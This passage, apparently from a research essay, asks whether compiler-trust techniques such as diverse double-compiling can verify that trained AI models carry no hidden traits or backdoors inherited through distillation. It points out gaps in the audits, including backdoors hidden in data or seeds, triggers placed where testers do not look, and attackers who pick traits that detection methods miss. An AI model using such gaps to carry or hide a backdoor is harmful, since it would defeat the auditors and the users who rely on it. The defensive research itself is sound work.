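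Another approach produces a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, so that nobody has to repeat the run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, consider such systems difficult to scale. They let an auditor repeat the training and challenge the trainer if the results differ, and they remove the rounding differences in three steps:

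1. Both sides calculate with more digits than they need.
2. They round the intermediate results to fewer digits. If one GPU gets 2.3141 and another 2.3142, both round to 2.31.
3. Some results fall close to a rounding boundary. For example, 2.3149 rounds to 2.31 but 2.3151 rounds to 2.32. The trainer records which way such results went, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

On three types of Nvidia GPU, this gave exactly the same weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. The method needed much less time and storage than proof-based systems. But GPT-2 is less than a hundredth the size of the largest model in Souly's poisoning study, and an auditor who repeats a whole run has to pay for about as much computing as the developer did. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

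A match would show that the stated data, code and random numbers produced the weights. The check would expose a developer who had secretly trained on something else or altered the weights afterwards, but not a backdoor in the data or in specially chosen random numbers, because the auditor would use the same data and numbers.

### Diverse double-compiling with models

An exact repeat of the training also uses the same earlier model, or the data it generated. If that model passes on a hidden trait, the retrained model will have the trait too. A self-reproducing trapdoor can pass Wheeler's regeneration check for the same reason. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem by starting from an unrelated compiler. The obvious counterpart for AI would start from an unrelated model.

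| In diverse double-compiling | Counterpart for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Compiler under test, cA | The new model, A |
| Its source, sA | The recipe Rₐ: training code, human-written data, random seeds and the prompts given to the earlier model |
| Parent compiler, cP | The earlier model, P, which answered those prompts |
| Parent's source, sP | The recipe for P, written Rₚ |
| Trusted compiler, cT | An unrelated model, T |

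Let t(R, M) be the model that results from following recipe R with model M answering the prompts. If the developer's account is true, A = t(Rₐ, P). The check would then be:

stage1 = t(Rₚ, T)

stage2 = t(Rₐ, stage1)

Even if no model has hidden behaviour and every training run is deterministic, T answers the prompts in Rₚ differently from the model that originally answered them, so stage1 is trained on different data and ends up with different weights from P. This is not yet a problem, because stage1 and the parent compiler are different files in Wheeler's procedure too.

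In the next step, two correct compilers built from sP must turn sA into the same executable, because sP specifies the output. A recipe for training a model does not specify its result this way. If Rₐ includes a request for a thousand arithmetic exercises, P and stage1 will write different exercises, and both sets may be good. Stage2 then trains on different data than A did and gets different weights. The files would differ whether or not P had a hidden trait, so the defender would learn nothing from the mismatch.

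This argument is based on how the procedure works, and nobody appears to have run the procedure on real models. Results from Vo and colleagues suggest the differences would be large. They trained eight teachers from the same original model, changing only the random seed, which also determined which examples each teacher saw. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so their students would have had very different amounts of data. An unrelated teacher would probably change the data even more.

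Wheeler's theorem that honest compilers produce a match has no counterpart for models. His other main theorem, that a match shows the executable corresponds to its source, would be of little use if honest models never matched. It also relies on a definition of correspondence, and there is none for trained models.

A defender could make exact matches possible again by saving everything P wrote and treating it as part of the source. Anyone could then retrain A from the saved data without running P. But after finding a match, the defender would still have to inspect the source, and a person cannot see a preference for owls in a list of numbers. Diverse double-compiling still works for the ordinary software around a model, such as the compilers used to build the training program.

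### Weaker checks

Without exact equality, a defender can compare how models behave. A developer could train two students with the same recipe, one on data from the usual teacher and one on data from an unrelated model family, and ask both the same questions. Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, and Kim and Choi did not detect any transfer from graders in another model family. A trait found in only one student would therefore be evidence that it came from that student's teacher.

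The comparison could still miss a trait that both students acquire. Draganov, Dur and colleagues showed in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that some hidden preferences cross between model families, although audits of the trained models sometimes detected them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that carefully selected examples of good and bad answers made several different models more sycophantic. The two teachers may also be less independent than they look. If one family was trained on text that the other generated, both could have the same trait, much as two compilers with separate source code may both descend from GCC.

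Testers can also miss hidden behaviour by using the wrong prompts. The tenth-generation owl students seemed normal without their usual instructions. In Sumit's experiments, one family's teachers responded to a trigger anywhere in a request, but their students responded mainly when it came at the end. A tester who placed the trigger only in the middle would have thought the students much safer than they were.

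Honest students also differ from each other, and those differences can hide small traits. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the random variation in what both students had in common was between 1.4 and 8.5 times as large as the effect of the grader's preference. They needed 8 to 28 pairs of training runs for each combination, with models of fewer than 2 billion parameters. No company could afford to repeat its largest training run that often, so anyone making a comparison on that scale would have to look for large effects or rely on smaller models.

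Sumit and colleagues recommend training another student on the same prompts without any teacher. If that student also has the backdoor, the cause is in the data, and replacing the teacher will not help. Other methods test for the trait directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identified and blocked traits without making the students worse at their tasks, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes one that detected traits hidden in selected data. Both methods were tested on traits that researchers had planted, and an attacker who knew the methods might choose a trait that they miss.

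*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote the training data and testing that model for unwanted traits, since the data itself may look harmless. A defender could also use these records to see which models have a common ancestor. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and training code as well as the finished model, and Kwon and colleagues want the tools for these checks to come from outside the company being audited.

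The closest counterpart to Guix's small binary seed would be a model trained only on text that people wrote, with no earlier model to supply data or grades. It could not inherit anything from another model, but it could still learn a backdoor from poisoned text. Developers would have to rely mostly on text from before language models became common, because the web contains a growing amount of model output. They would also lose the help from earlier models that made distillation popular, so the new model would probably be less capable than the models it was meant to check.
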